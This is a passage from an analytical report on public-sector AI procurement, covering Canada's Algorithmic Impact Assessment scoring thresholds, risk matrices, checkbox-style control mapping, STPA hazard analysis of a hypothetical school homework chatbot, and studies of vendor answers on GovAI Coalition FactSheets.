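The duties in the table appear in both the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the revision set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Requirements for notices, staff training and explanations to the people affected also vary by level, and the 2024 proposal changed several of them. Some duties, such as testing the data and the model for bias before launch, apply at every level.

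The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps officials prioritise benefit claims record a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low to earn the deduction, but the tool was already at Level I, the low end of the scale, and needed no expert review.

### One point of paperwork

The deduction matters much more near a boundary between levels. A hypothetical system that decides applications for a small grant has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. Its mitigation score is 61 out of 77, or 79%, so it gets no deduction.

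Without changing the software, the team then publishes a document it already had, describing how it tests its data for bias. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about whether this testing process is publicly available. Suppose the answer is worth one point. The mitigation score rises to 62, just over 80%, so the raw score of 90 falls to 76.5. That is 45% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II. A human no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

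The same can happen to any system with a raw score of roughly 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149. Outside those ranges, the deduction doesn't change the level.

The mitigation points mostly reward having a process. Typical questions cover whether the department has documented its tests, logged changes to the model and consulted the people affected. A few concern the system itself, such as whether it can give reasons for its decisions. A department could answer yes to the question about bias testing whatever the tests found. During the design phase, many of the questions are in the future tense, so a department can earn points for promises, although it has to complete the assessment again before launch. There is still a fair argument for the deduction, because a department with 62 mitigation points has probably done a good deal of useful work, and publishing the test process lets outsiders criticise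 it.

The threshold also gives teams no scoring incentive to improve a little when they are far below it, or to keep improving once they have passed it. Going from 20 points to 60 earns no deduction, and going from 62 to 77 earns no further deduction.

Missing knowledge can also lower the score. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guidance tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it treats an unknown danger as if it were absent. Australia's instruction to choose the higher rating when unsure is much safer.

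The Canadian process relies on self-assessment, as the research group World Privacy Forum (2024) points out, and nobody outside the department has to confirm the answers before it computes the score. An expert reviews the system only if that score puts it at Level II or above. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable, because an earlier version of the tool had maximums of 126 and 46. The public can also see the label without its qualifications. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* tells applicants that an assessment "concluded that the tool has little to no impact on Canadians". Officers still make every decision to refuse a passport, so the rating may well be right. But "little to no impact" is the name of the lowest band, and a system can score a quarter of the available risk points and still receive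 it.

### Is a flawed matrix better than none?

People who use risk matrices professionally know about most of these problems and still use them. Julian Talbot argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes the ranking somewhat more consistent, and promotes discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. A school can also fill one in quickly, while few schools could pay for a quantitative risk model. In a separate article, Talbot adds that critics such as Cox test the matrix in isolation from the inputs people bring to it, much as a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose doesn't reflect how patients take it.

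The argument about discussion has some support. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) had university students complete several impact assessments, including Canada's, and found preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how they saw the risks of generative AI. The finding doesn't show whether the students would have bought or built anything safer. It also supports asking the questions more than it supports the arithmetic, since a group can name possible harms and argue about them without multiplying scores.

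Discussion can also waste time if it is about the wrong thing. Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in the matter because it sells risk management software, complains that people spend time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. It would rather they mapped out how accidents could happen and checked that the critical controls were reliable. That seems right for the chatbot. The school would learn more from an hour spent sending trial alerts to the safeguarding lead than from an hour spent choosing between "unlikely" and "possible".

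It is harder to say whether matrices beat unaided judgement. Cox's worst case compares a matrix with chance, but a school's real alternative is the opinion of whoever is in the room. Someone who has never bought AI may forget self-harm, and a matrix that already lists it would clearly help. But the same inexperienced person has to supply the bands. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) stresses how subjective such scores can be, and relays the writer Douglas Hubbard's warning that standards endorse these methods despite their flaws. Cox remarked that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, which is a reason to avoid confident claims either way.

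Talbot's defence is strongest for workshops where the rating is a by-product that everyone can ignore afterwards. In procurement, the rating usually has consequences. One medium rating triggers a full assessment in Australia, and one mitigation point can remove a human decision-maker in Canada. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people also use matrices to justify proposals and to show that a control has worked. Someone who wants the project to proceed therefore has a reason to lower a likelihood by a band, and nothing in the matrix would reveal the change.

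A buyer can keep most of the benefit of a risk matrix by writing the estimates beside the bands, giving a range where it is unsure, and noting who would use the product. Anyone could then see that risk B is worse than risk A. The buyer should treat scores of 8 and 9 as a tie until somebody has looked at the estimates behind them.

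## Does matching one control to each risk produce checkbox safety?

After rating a risk, the buyer has to decide what would count as dealing with it. The simplest approach is one-to-one mapping: each risk in the spreadsheet gets a single control, and the risk counts as handled once the control exists. The charge against this approach is that it produces checkbox safety, meaning work that satisfies the listed requirement without reducing the harm behind it. The argument runs as follows:

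1. The buyer closes each risk by naming one control.
2. The buyer checks that the control exists, without checking that it works.
3. Vendors therefore supply the cheapest control that fits the row.
4. The rows fill up while the harm carries on.

The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### What the published frameworks contain

Buyers can take a ready-made list of controls from a published framework, and the main frameworks do not pair risks and controls one to one. In 2024 NIST, the US government's standards agency, published guidance on generative AI with tables of suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. The suggestion to write an acceptable use policy has four tags, including data privacy and abusive content. The "information security" tag appears on actions as different as evaluating the system's safety measures and making sure somebody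 can switch the system off.

NIST (2026) did something similar in a draft on securing predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Of the 11 controls the draft covers in detail, five list more than one type of attack, and one type of attack appears under four controls. The wider project was still under way in October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

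The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards, publishes a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The first version had 243 controls in 18 domains (Catteddu, 2025, *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*). Each row lists who is responsible for the control (such as the cloud host, the model's developer or the company that builds the application), which layer of the technology it covers, when in the product's life it applies, and which of nine threats it addresses. Even if each control addressed only one threat, there would be an average of 27 controls per threat.

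The July 2026 version has 247 controls and a questionnaire of 320 questions. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) also reports how far other frameworks cover these controls. NIST's AI guidance fully covers 18 of the 247, partly covers 119 and does not cover the other 110. Bregkou considers this unsurprising, because NIST wrote about risks and left infrastructure security to other documents. But a vendor with good answers to one framework may therefore have few answers to the other.

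The nine threats are also mostly security threats, such as data poisoning and model theft. None plainly covers a chatbot that gives a distressed pupil a bad answer even though nobody has tampered with it. A school that relied on the matrix would probably have to add its own row on self-harm.

Strict one-to-one mapping therefore seems to come mainly from buyers simplifying richer frameworks, though how often they do this is uncertain. The format encourages it, since a spreadsheet cell has room for one short answer and a school business manager may have forty rows to fill. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends a separate record for each risk scenario, but people are expected to combine responses within that record. In its driving example, people use seat belts and airbags to reduce injuries and buy insurance to share the cost.

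### Does anyone check that the control works?

There is better evidence that buyers check only that a control exists. City IT staff do not usually ask whether a product does what its vendor claims, and Canada's mitigation score mostly rewards departments for having a process. The same gap exists in the Unified Control Framework, a set of 42 controls for 50 risk scenarios from the company Credo AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) reports that the Unified Control Framework leaves independent verification out of its scope, so an organisation can match a control to the right regulation without anyone carrying it out. Emphasising this gap helps the paper's case for its own measure to fill it, but the point is sound.

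The frameworks generally call for buyers to do more than match one control to each risk. NIST wants a competent assessor to confirm that controls are effective by examining and testing them and interviewing the people involved. The Cloud Security Alliance supplies auditing guidelines with its matrix, and a vendor can follow a self-assessment with an outside audit.

One of NIST's examples shows how a ticked box can hide the risk that remains after a control is in place. A company worried about theft of a computer in its reception area fits a lock cable, but still considers theft likely because the area is often unattended. The owner accepts the risk because the loss would be about $2,000 and the computer holds no confidential information. A spreadsheet that matched one control to each risk would record only that the company has a lock cable, and the next reader would assume that the computer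 was safe.

A control that passes a test may also stop working later. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI security. A vendor's tender response describes the product at one moment, often months before any pupil uses it.

### Do vendors choose the cheapest control?

Under the multitask argument, matching one control to each risk should produce checkbox safety, because a vendor gains nothing in the tender from effort that the buyer can't see. There is little direct evidence about AI vendors.

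A control can be cheap and still work well, as a password rule does. Reusing a component is also cheap, and it is often sensible engineering because a team can test one component more thoroughly than three. A homework chatbot might have a filter on what pupils type, a filter on what the model writes and a monitor that reviews finished conversations, all built on one classifier (software that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless"). Each fills a different row of the spreadsheet, so the school may mistake three ticks for three separate layers of protection.

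### Three ticks, one classifier

Suppose each of these three controls misses 10% of harmful outputs, and a harmful output goes undetected only if all three miss it.

If the controls fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all rely on one classifier, they tend to miss the same outputs, and up to 10% get through. (The figure is lower if one of the controls also has some check of its own.)

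Most real products probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each control misses 1,000 of 10,000 harmful outputs, and 500 of those are missed by all three. Each control also misses 500 of the remaining 9,500, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, all three controls miss only one or two of the same outputs. In total, about 501 harmful outputs, or 5%, get past all three controls.

The table shows how many of 10,000 harmful outputs would get through as the vendor adds controls.

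| Number of controls | Independent misses | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |

The spreadsheet shows the same three ticks in every case. When the controls share half their misses, a fourth control gives the vendor another tick and stops about one more harmful output in 10,000. The school would be much better off with a single control that missed 2%, which would let through 200 of the 10,000.

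AI products are likely to share failures. NIST notes that foundation models (the large general models that companies build products on) are difficult to train, so companies reuse a limited number of them extensively. It suggests that organisations consider special risk levels for this "algorithmic monoculture". Two filters from different suppliers may run on the same model, or their developers may have overlooked the same slang.

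Sometimes the event that a control guards against also disables the control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards, describes an aircraft with a system for removing smoke if a battery malfunctioned. In 2013 a battery malfunctioned, and the fault shut down the unit that powered the system. The system's valves could not move, so it could not properly direct the smoke away from the cabin.

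A buyer can detect shared failures without knowing how the product works inside. The vendor runs all three controls on the same 1,000 harmful outputs and reports how many get past all three. That number should be about one if the failures are independent, 50 if half of them are shared and 100 if they all are. Testing each control separately can't distinguish these cases, because each control catches 90% of the outputs in every case. The number could also be zero, since three controls that each miss 10% could in principle catch everything if each is strong where the others are weak.

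### Controls that cause trouble elsewhere

A one-to-one mapping also leaves out any effect a control has on risks outside its own row. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries with their engines off, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the whole ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A spreadsheet row on theft would have shown the device as a working control and left out its effect on the ferries.

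For the school chatbot, the obvious conflict is between safety and privacy. To detect distress, the vendor has to monitor what pupils write, which may include things they don't want any adult to read. Some pupils may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about the monitoring, and the detector would then miss their distress. In the spreadsheet, privacy would be a separate row with its own control, such as deleting all conversations after 30 days. Both controls would be ticked, even though the deletion could remove the records that would show the safeguarding lead how a pupil's messages have changed since September.

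Other harms occur even though no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to turn the engines off when sensors in the legs detected a landing. Engineers knew the sensors would also produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both met their specifications, so a checklist that covered each part separately would have passed them.

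### How STPA would treat the chatbot

The handbook teaches systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that come from interactions as well as broken parts. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI and tried it on three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps would also work for the homework chatbot.

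The analyst begins with the losses that people want to avoid, such as injury to a pupil or loss of a pupil's privacy, and then identifies hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that a pupil is in distress and no responsible adult knows. The analyst then inverts the hazard into a constraint, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains. In this case, a responsible adult must learn of a pupil's distress in time to help. The constraint describes the result that the detector and alert required by the spreadsheet row are supposed to achieve.

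Next the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The vendor sets the detector's sensitivity, the detector sends alerts, and the safeguarding lead decides whether to speak to the pupil. The diagram also shows feedback, which is the information each controller receives about what is happening. The safeguarding lead gets alerts, but the vendor may get nothing back from the school. This gap is much easier to see in a diagram than in a spreadsheet.

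In the third step, the analyst asks how each action could be unsafe. For the alert, the answers might look like this (the examples are invented):

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| No alert when the lead needs one | A pupil uses slang for self-harm that the detector doesn't recognise |
| An alert when nothing is wrong | A class writes essays on *Hamlet*, and 30 pupils trigger alerts |
| An alert at the wrong time | It goes out at 11 p.m. on Friday, and the lead reads it on Monday |
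| Alerts that stop too soon | The system sends one alert per pupil per term, so the lead never learns that a pupil has got worse |

A test of the detector would cover the slang and perhaps the essays. The trial alert would confirm that a message arrives, but not that anyone reads it over a weekend.

Finally, the analyst works out how these situations could arise. Suppose the vendor hears about a missed case and makes the detector more sensitive. Alerts at one school rise from two a week to forty. The lead reads them all at first, then starts to skim and overlooks the one that matters. The vendor hears no complaints and assumes the change worked. All this happens even though the detector is better than before, every email arrives and the spreadsheet is complete.

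Rismani and colleagues found that feedback of this kind was missing between the teams that build AI systems, and that some users misunderstood how a system works. They also found that retraining, updates or wider use can change a system faster than people adapt its safeguards, a cause they consider unique to AI. The analysis ends in a list of requirements. For the chatbot, these might be that the lead acknowledges every alert, that an unanswered alert goes to a deputy within an hour, and that the school can report false alarms to the vendor.

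It is unclear whether a public buyer could afford this kind of analysis. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. But Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and the older methods were also elaborate engineering analyses. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. For the insulin system alone, Rismani's team met with researchers every month for eight months. The team did not measure whether the analysis made any of the three products safer.

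AI may eventually reduce the cost of STPA, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and found hazards in the tools themselves, such as emailing a report before anyone has resolved its errors. For now, a single school is unlikely to commission an STPA for a chatbot. A vendor could do one, or a national body could do one for a whole class of products and turn the findings into checklist rows that schools can use.

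### What a plain list does well

A row that pairs one control with one name makes somebody responsible, which is valuable in a large organisation. NIST observes that many notorious security incidents happened because senior leaders did not know that lower-level managers were accepting serious risks. The AI Controls Matrix also assigns responsibility across companies, which matters when one firm trains a model, another hosts the chatbot that uses it, and a third sells the chatbot to schools.

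Plain lists are also easy to audit. An outsider can pick any row, ask for the evidence and see whether it supports the claim, whereas checking a control diagram requires understanding the whole system. Lists also prevent omissions, which probably helps an inexperienced buyer more than refining how the controls fit together.

### The test from surgery

Hospitals have tested whether short checklists reduce deaths, but nobody has done this for AI procurement. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking that the patient has had antibiotics, which the operating team goes through at set points before, during and after the operation. Each item guards against a familiar mistake, so the checklist comes close to matching one control to each risk.

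*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied the introduction of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, where local teams taught staff how to use it. Deaths fell by almost half, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, a result that *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* also reports. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined the effects of adopting such checklists across a whole province. It was the largest of the 13 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

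| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | About 109,000 and 106,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The small changes in Ontario could easily have been due to chance, but the study was large enough to rule out anything like a halving of deaths. Its margin of error (an odds ratio between 0.80 and 1.03) is still consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth.

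The difference has several plausible explanations. In an editorial alongside the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that staff had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they completed it, and the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, which would be remarkable for a new practice. Urbach and colleagues suggested that more intensive team training or better monitoring of compliance might have produced a larger effect. They also compared only three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted the checklist, and habits may not have changed that soon.

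The earlier study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed to the fall in deaths. Staff who know researchers are watching may take more care in general. The eight hospitals, some of them in poor countries, also began with twice Ontario's death rate, so they had more room to improve.

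Training is a plausible but unproven explanation. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths there went from 0.9% to 1.0%, though with only 6,935 patients, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Infections after colorectal operations fell by about half, the only clear change among the nine outcomes listed.

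A smaller study of urinary catheters comes closer to showing checkbox safety, because documentation improved more clearly than care. After a hospital introduced a checklist, the share of patients with a doctor's written order for the catheter rose from 43% to 63%. Appropriate use of catheters also rose, but that increase could have been due to chance. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* rates the study at high risk of bias, so its results are only suggestive.

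Procurement checklists are probably less effective than surgical ones. A surgical team uses its checklist with the patient in the room, and doctors already know that the listed precautions are worthwhile. A vendor fills in a compliance spreadsheet about pupils it will never meet, and often lists controls whose value nobody has established. If near-perfect compliance with surgical checklists in Ontario went with little or no change in deaths, a fully ticked checklist from a vendor should not reassure a school very much.

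### When one control is enough

Matching one control to each risk can produce checkbox safety, where every row of the checklist is filled but harm persists. Most of that harm comes from failing to check the controls rather than from having too few, and one tested control can protect pupils better than three untested ones.

One control per risk is enough when the control is known to work, a buyer can check whether it is in place, and it neither depends on the controls for other risks nor interferes with them. Many account and data security items meet these conditions. For example, closing accounts on the day staff leave removes most of the risk that a former teacher can still log in, and more controls would add little.

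Matching one control to each risk does harm when the buyer treats a partial control as a complete one. This is most likely for behavioural properties, because filters and detectors always miss something, and for any control that relies on a busy person to respond. The mistake matters most when the potential harm is severe. The self-harm row meets all of these conditions, and so would a row on jailbreaking if every defence ran on the same classifier.

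The school can keep its spreadsheet, with one row and one owner for each risk, but list several controls in each row and add a column for what each control depends on. If "the vendor's classifier" appears in that column three times, the school can ask for a test of those three controls together. It can also ask the vendor to show that the whole arrangement works, through an outcome test or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for its use). For the self-harm row, the school could begin by sending a trial alert late on a Friday and recording when somebody answers.

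## What do vendors reveal, and what do officials learn, from AI questionnaires?

A buyer can't list what each control depends on unless the vendor explains how its product works. Public bodies usually ask for this explanation in a questionnaire. Of these questionnaires, researchers have studied the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet most closely.

### The GovAI FactSheet

The coalition began after San José, California, asked companies about privacy and their use of data in 2023 and found them hesitant to reply, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other governments had met the same reluctance, and about 50 agencies held a first meeting that November. The coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies, and vendors had submitted more than 50 FactSheets, according to slides from the GovAI Coalition (2025).

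The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions for vendors. Topics include the data used to train and test the system, its current performance, its biases and the conditions in which it works badly. Vendors must also state whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can see the results. No question covers jailbreak attempts or users in distress, so a school might learn little about how the system handles self-harm, even from a full set of answers.

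Some agencies send the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* to vendors during early talks, before any tender. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, where agencies can look for products. An early version of the form warned vendors that their answers might become public.

Submitting a FactSheet has in practice become a condition for joining the coalition or selling to its members, although 50 forms among 850 agencies suggest that many members buy AI without one. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, so a vendor can pass by writing something in every box, and each government is left to judge whether the answers are accurate.

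### What 39 completed FactSheets contained

*Disclosure or Marketing?*, an April 2026 paper by Blaine Kuehnert, Nari Johnson, Ravit Dotan and Hoda Heidari, analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of them independently scored the answers on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information.

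| Subject | Results for the 39 FactSheets |
|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 scored 3 |
| Training data | 22 scored 1, 10 scored 2 and 7 scored 3 |
| Performance | 21 reported no results, and none scored 3 |

Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, such as helping staff with building permits. They were much vaguer about training data. One had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying of what, and another had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Most FactSheets also scored 1 on how the company governs its AI. Some vendors left the governance boxes blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress.

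Of the 21 FactSheets with no performance results, 18 did mention a way of measuring performance. An answer that scored 1 said an office chatbot had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback. An answer that scored 2 gave a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, but did not describe the test. To score 3, a vendor had to describe its method and results, who ran the test, and when it would test again.

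For the homework chatbot, an answer that deserved a 3 might read (the figures are invented): "Safeguarding staff from four schools wrote 400 conversations, half of which should have triggered an alert. The detector's May version caught 182 of those 200 and raised nine false alarms on the other 200. We repeat the test before every update." A school could use this answer to estimate how many alerts its safeguarding lead would receive, or to ask about the 18 conversations that the detector missed.

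None of the evaluations that vendors reported used a public dataset. The figures are hard to compare because each vendor chooses its own test. If vendor A tests its chatbot mostly on easy questions and vendor B uses equal numbers of easy and hard ones, vendor A could report a higher score even if its chatbot is no better.

| | Easy questions answered correctly | Hard questions answered correctly | Share of easy questions in the test | Reported accuracy |
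|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 95% | 45% | 90% | 90% |
| Vendor B | 98% | 62% | 50% | 80% |

B's chatbot is better at both kinds of question, but a buyer who saw only the last column would choose A. (These figures are also invented.) Instead of accuracy, some vendors reported business results, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time. Such results are useful to know, but they don't measure the quality of the reports.

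The scores rate the vendors' documents, not their products, so a vendor that scored 1 may have tested its system thoroughly and chosen not to publish the results. The sample may also make vendors in general look better than they are, since these vendors had volunteered to take part in a coalition devoted to responsible AI. But some might have disclosed more in a confidential tender than in a registry that competitors can read.

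### Why vendors leave things out

Vendors told the researchers that they held back information partly because public records laws let anyone, including a competitor, request documents that a government holds. "Everything's FOIAed", said one vendor, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. The risk of disclosure especially worried small companies, because they had few lawyers to advise them. Vendors regarded their prompts and their methods for adapting models as their main advantage over rivals, and feared that detailed answers would help others copy them.

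Vendors that rent their models could not answer some questions about training data. Some stressed that they integrated AI rather than created it, or that performance depended on how the customer used the product. Several suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form, so that they could tick a box and describe only their own work.

These reasons better explain why vendors omitted information about training data than why they omitted performance results. A vendor can test its finished chatbot without knowing how another company trained the model inside, and an error rate reveals very little about how the product works. Some vendors may have had no results, or poor ones. Kuehnert and colleagues could not tell which, and deliberately drew no conclusions about vendors' motives from the text of the forms.

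Marketing probably explains some of it. Vendors told the researchers they hoped the registry would attract attention and help them stand out from competitors. One vendor promised on its form to "revolutionize government operations". Some buyers encouraged this approach. A finance specialist in a small city cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

In principle, a vendor that leaves a box blank should lose sales if buyers assume that a missing result is a bad one. The vendor with the best result would therefore publish it, the second best would then have to do the same, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. This works only if buyers read the answers, understand them and are prepared to go elsewhere.

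Making the form compulsory would not necessarily produce better answers. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require fact sheets from AI vendors before they award or renew a contract. This requirement would reach vendors that now ignore the form, but a vendor could still give an answer as vague as "high accuracy". Kuehnert and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure may have many of the same weaknesses, and suggest studying whether more specific demands work better. They mention New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which prescribes how auditors measure bias.

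The wording of a question can also lead vendors to offer reassurance. California has a shorter form for generative AI, the Department of General Services' *GenAI Reporting and FactSheet* (2024). Vendors must sign it, and must update it if they later use AI they have not reported. In one item, they must explain how the system "is not adversely affecting" decisions on matters such as housing and employment. A vendor whose system does adversely affect those decisions has no obvious place to report this.

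### Security certificates fill the gap

Agencies that can't judge a vendor's answers often look for a certificate instead. Kuehnert and colleagues found that they rely on SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and on standards from ISO, an international standards body. Agencies treat these as signs that a company is competently run. The researchers found no comparable certificate for how a model behaves, whether it is biased or whether it suits a particular use, so agencies have to rely on what the vendor chooses to disclose about those subjects.

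The FactSheet has a similar imbalance. Its question about certificates appears under data protection and lists SOC 2, HIPAA, FERPA and CJIS as examples. All four concern security or privacy, and HIPAA and FERPA are American laws rather than certificates.

This gives vendors a reason to work on security first. Suppose the chatbot vendor can spend 60 days either preparing for a security audit or testing how the chatbot handles conversations about self-harm. Every public buyer will recognise the security certificate, even those who know nothing about AI, and so will many companies. Few buyers could assess the self-harm results, which would appear beside a competitor's claim of "high accuracy". The multitask argument predicts that the vendor will choose the audit, though Kuehnert and colleagues did not examine how vendors divided their engineers' time.

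Security certificates are still useful because a school has good reason to ask who can read its pupils' private conversations with a chatbot. But the answer is not evidence of what the chatbot will say to those pupils.

Some governments are trying to create the missing certificates. In March 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to develop certification standards for AI vendors, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). The GovAI Coalition has discussed a vendor badge with levels based on the quality of vendors' FactSheets. Kuehnert and colleagues advise against basing a quality certificate on FactSheets alone. A badge awarded that way would mostly reward vendors for writing well about their products.

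### Officials who cannot interpret the answers or insist on better ones

A full answer helps only if someone can interpret it. Johnson and colleagues examined this problem in interviews with US city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. They found the cities through professional contacts, because employees were wary of talking to strangers, and checked the employees' accounts against the cities' handbooks, policies and contract templates.

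One privacy manager's department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" the manager asked. Several employees wanted clear thresholds, but the groups that write AI purchasing guidance had deliberately left these to each city, reasoning that cities differ in how much risk they will accept. When another city bought a chatbot, nobody raised the possibility that it could give false answers. Vendors tended not to volunteer basic information, and many officials learned much of what they knew about AI from sales staff.

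The people who send out the questionnaires may never see purchases made outside a tender. One city's employee believed it had never bought any AI, although colleagues said it had. Such gaps are avoidable, since another city put even donated software through a central review and required a contract for it.

When officials did ask questions, vendors often refused to answer. Some cited intellectual property and would not complete a FactSheet. Others would not reveal whether they trained their models on a city's data, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups. Cities had even less power after signing a contract. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that it was entitled to only five support calls.

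The exceptions suggest that an official's authority matters as much as the wording of the question. In one city, where council policy required an AI review, the chief data officer refused to buy a product after the vendor said that basic performance information was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A vendor that learns this has little reason to answer the next questionnaire properly.

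These interviews date from the first year of most AI review schemes, and cities have had time to improve. But states still have a similar problem, because many of the AI officers they are quickly appointing lack staff, funding or authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), which reports a survey by the association of state chief information officers.

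### Earlier warnings from Canada and the World Economic Forum

Researchers had already described many of these weaknesses in older checklists. In 2020, the World Economic Forum published *AI Procurement in a Box* as a model that governments could adapt. Some of its advice would be familiar to any purchasing officer, such as how to assess bids and involve people from several disciplines. It also gives technical advice, such as making a system auditable from end to end by keeping a log of how its makers trained and tested it.

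Shen and colleagues had asked whether experts could check the technical items in this guide and in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied the same two documents to see whether ordinary officials could do so, and talked to officials who had seen the checklists in use in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that a checklist works as a reminder for an expert, as a pilot's checklist does, but can't make a purchasing officer an expert.

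To test this, a Harvard laboratory looked for ways to obey the text of the Forum's guidelines while defeating their purpose. Most of the tricks involved reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor could avoid explaining its system by claiming the algorithm was too complex, and an official might not know that a simpler model could work just as well. A vendor of software for prioritising vaccinations could list patients' ages, races and insurance status but leave out how many had weak immune systems, and an official who didn't know to look for that figure would think the form was complete. The exercise shows that such evasions are possible, but not how often vendors use them.

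Even an honest answer can mislead a novice. A vendor asked for the bias tests in Canada's directive might report that its tool for predicting reoffending is 90% accurate for both black and white defendants. The tool would still discriminate if its mistakes usually rated black defendants as too dangerous and white defendants as too safe. An expert would ask for the two kinds of error separately.

Zick and colleagues also found AI systems that did not go through the checklists. One city paid for a study that used cameras and AI to analyse parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood, but the study cost too little to trigger a full review. A welfare department bought case management software without expecting it to contain AI, but the software used AI to decide which claims staff saw first. In Brazil, the government built most of its AI itself, so a purchasing checklist did not apply. Some officials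 didn't know the checklists existed.

Zick and colleagues' third concern was secrecy. They wanted governments to publish enough about each system, including details of its training data and performance, for outsiders to find errors that even experts miss. They thought a list of algorithms alone would be inadequate.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven, with Canada going furthest on publication. Its public AI register is supposed to include how each model was trained and how departments check for bias, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026). The government consulted the public on the register early in 2026, and a second version is due by the end of the year. In the United States, Zick and colleagues had hoped that a 2023 executive order would bring more AI experts into the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January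 2025. GAO found in 2026 that companies had sometimes introduced AI to federal agencies that had not set out to buy any.

### Did the questions change any products?

None of these three studies measured whether a product changed. Kuehnert and colleagues read each FactSheet once, Johnson and colleagues interviewed only buyers, and Zick and colleagues talked to officials and analysed texts. So their findings can't show whether questionnaires make AI safer.

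A question could improve a product even if the vendor's answer is poor. An engineer who has to fill in the box on performance may discover that nobody has tested the system, and run the first test. The vendor might then fix the worst fault but still publish only "high accuracy". A vendor can also hire a better writer and raise its score from 1 to 2 without improving the product.

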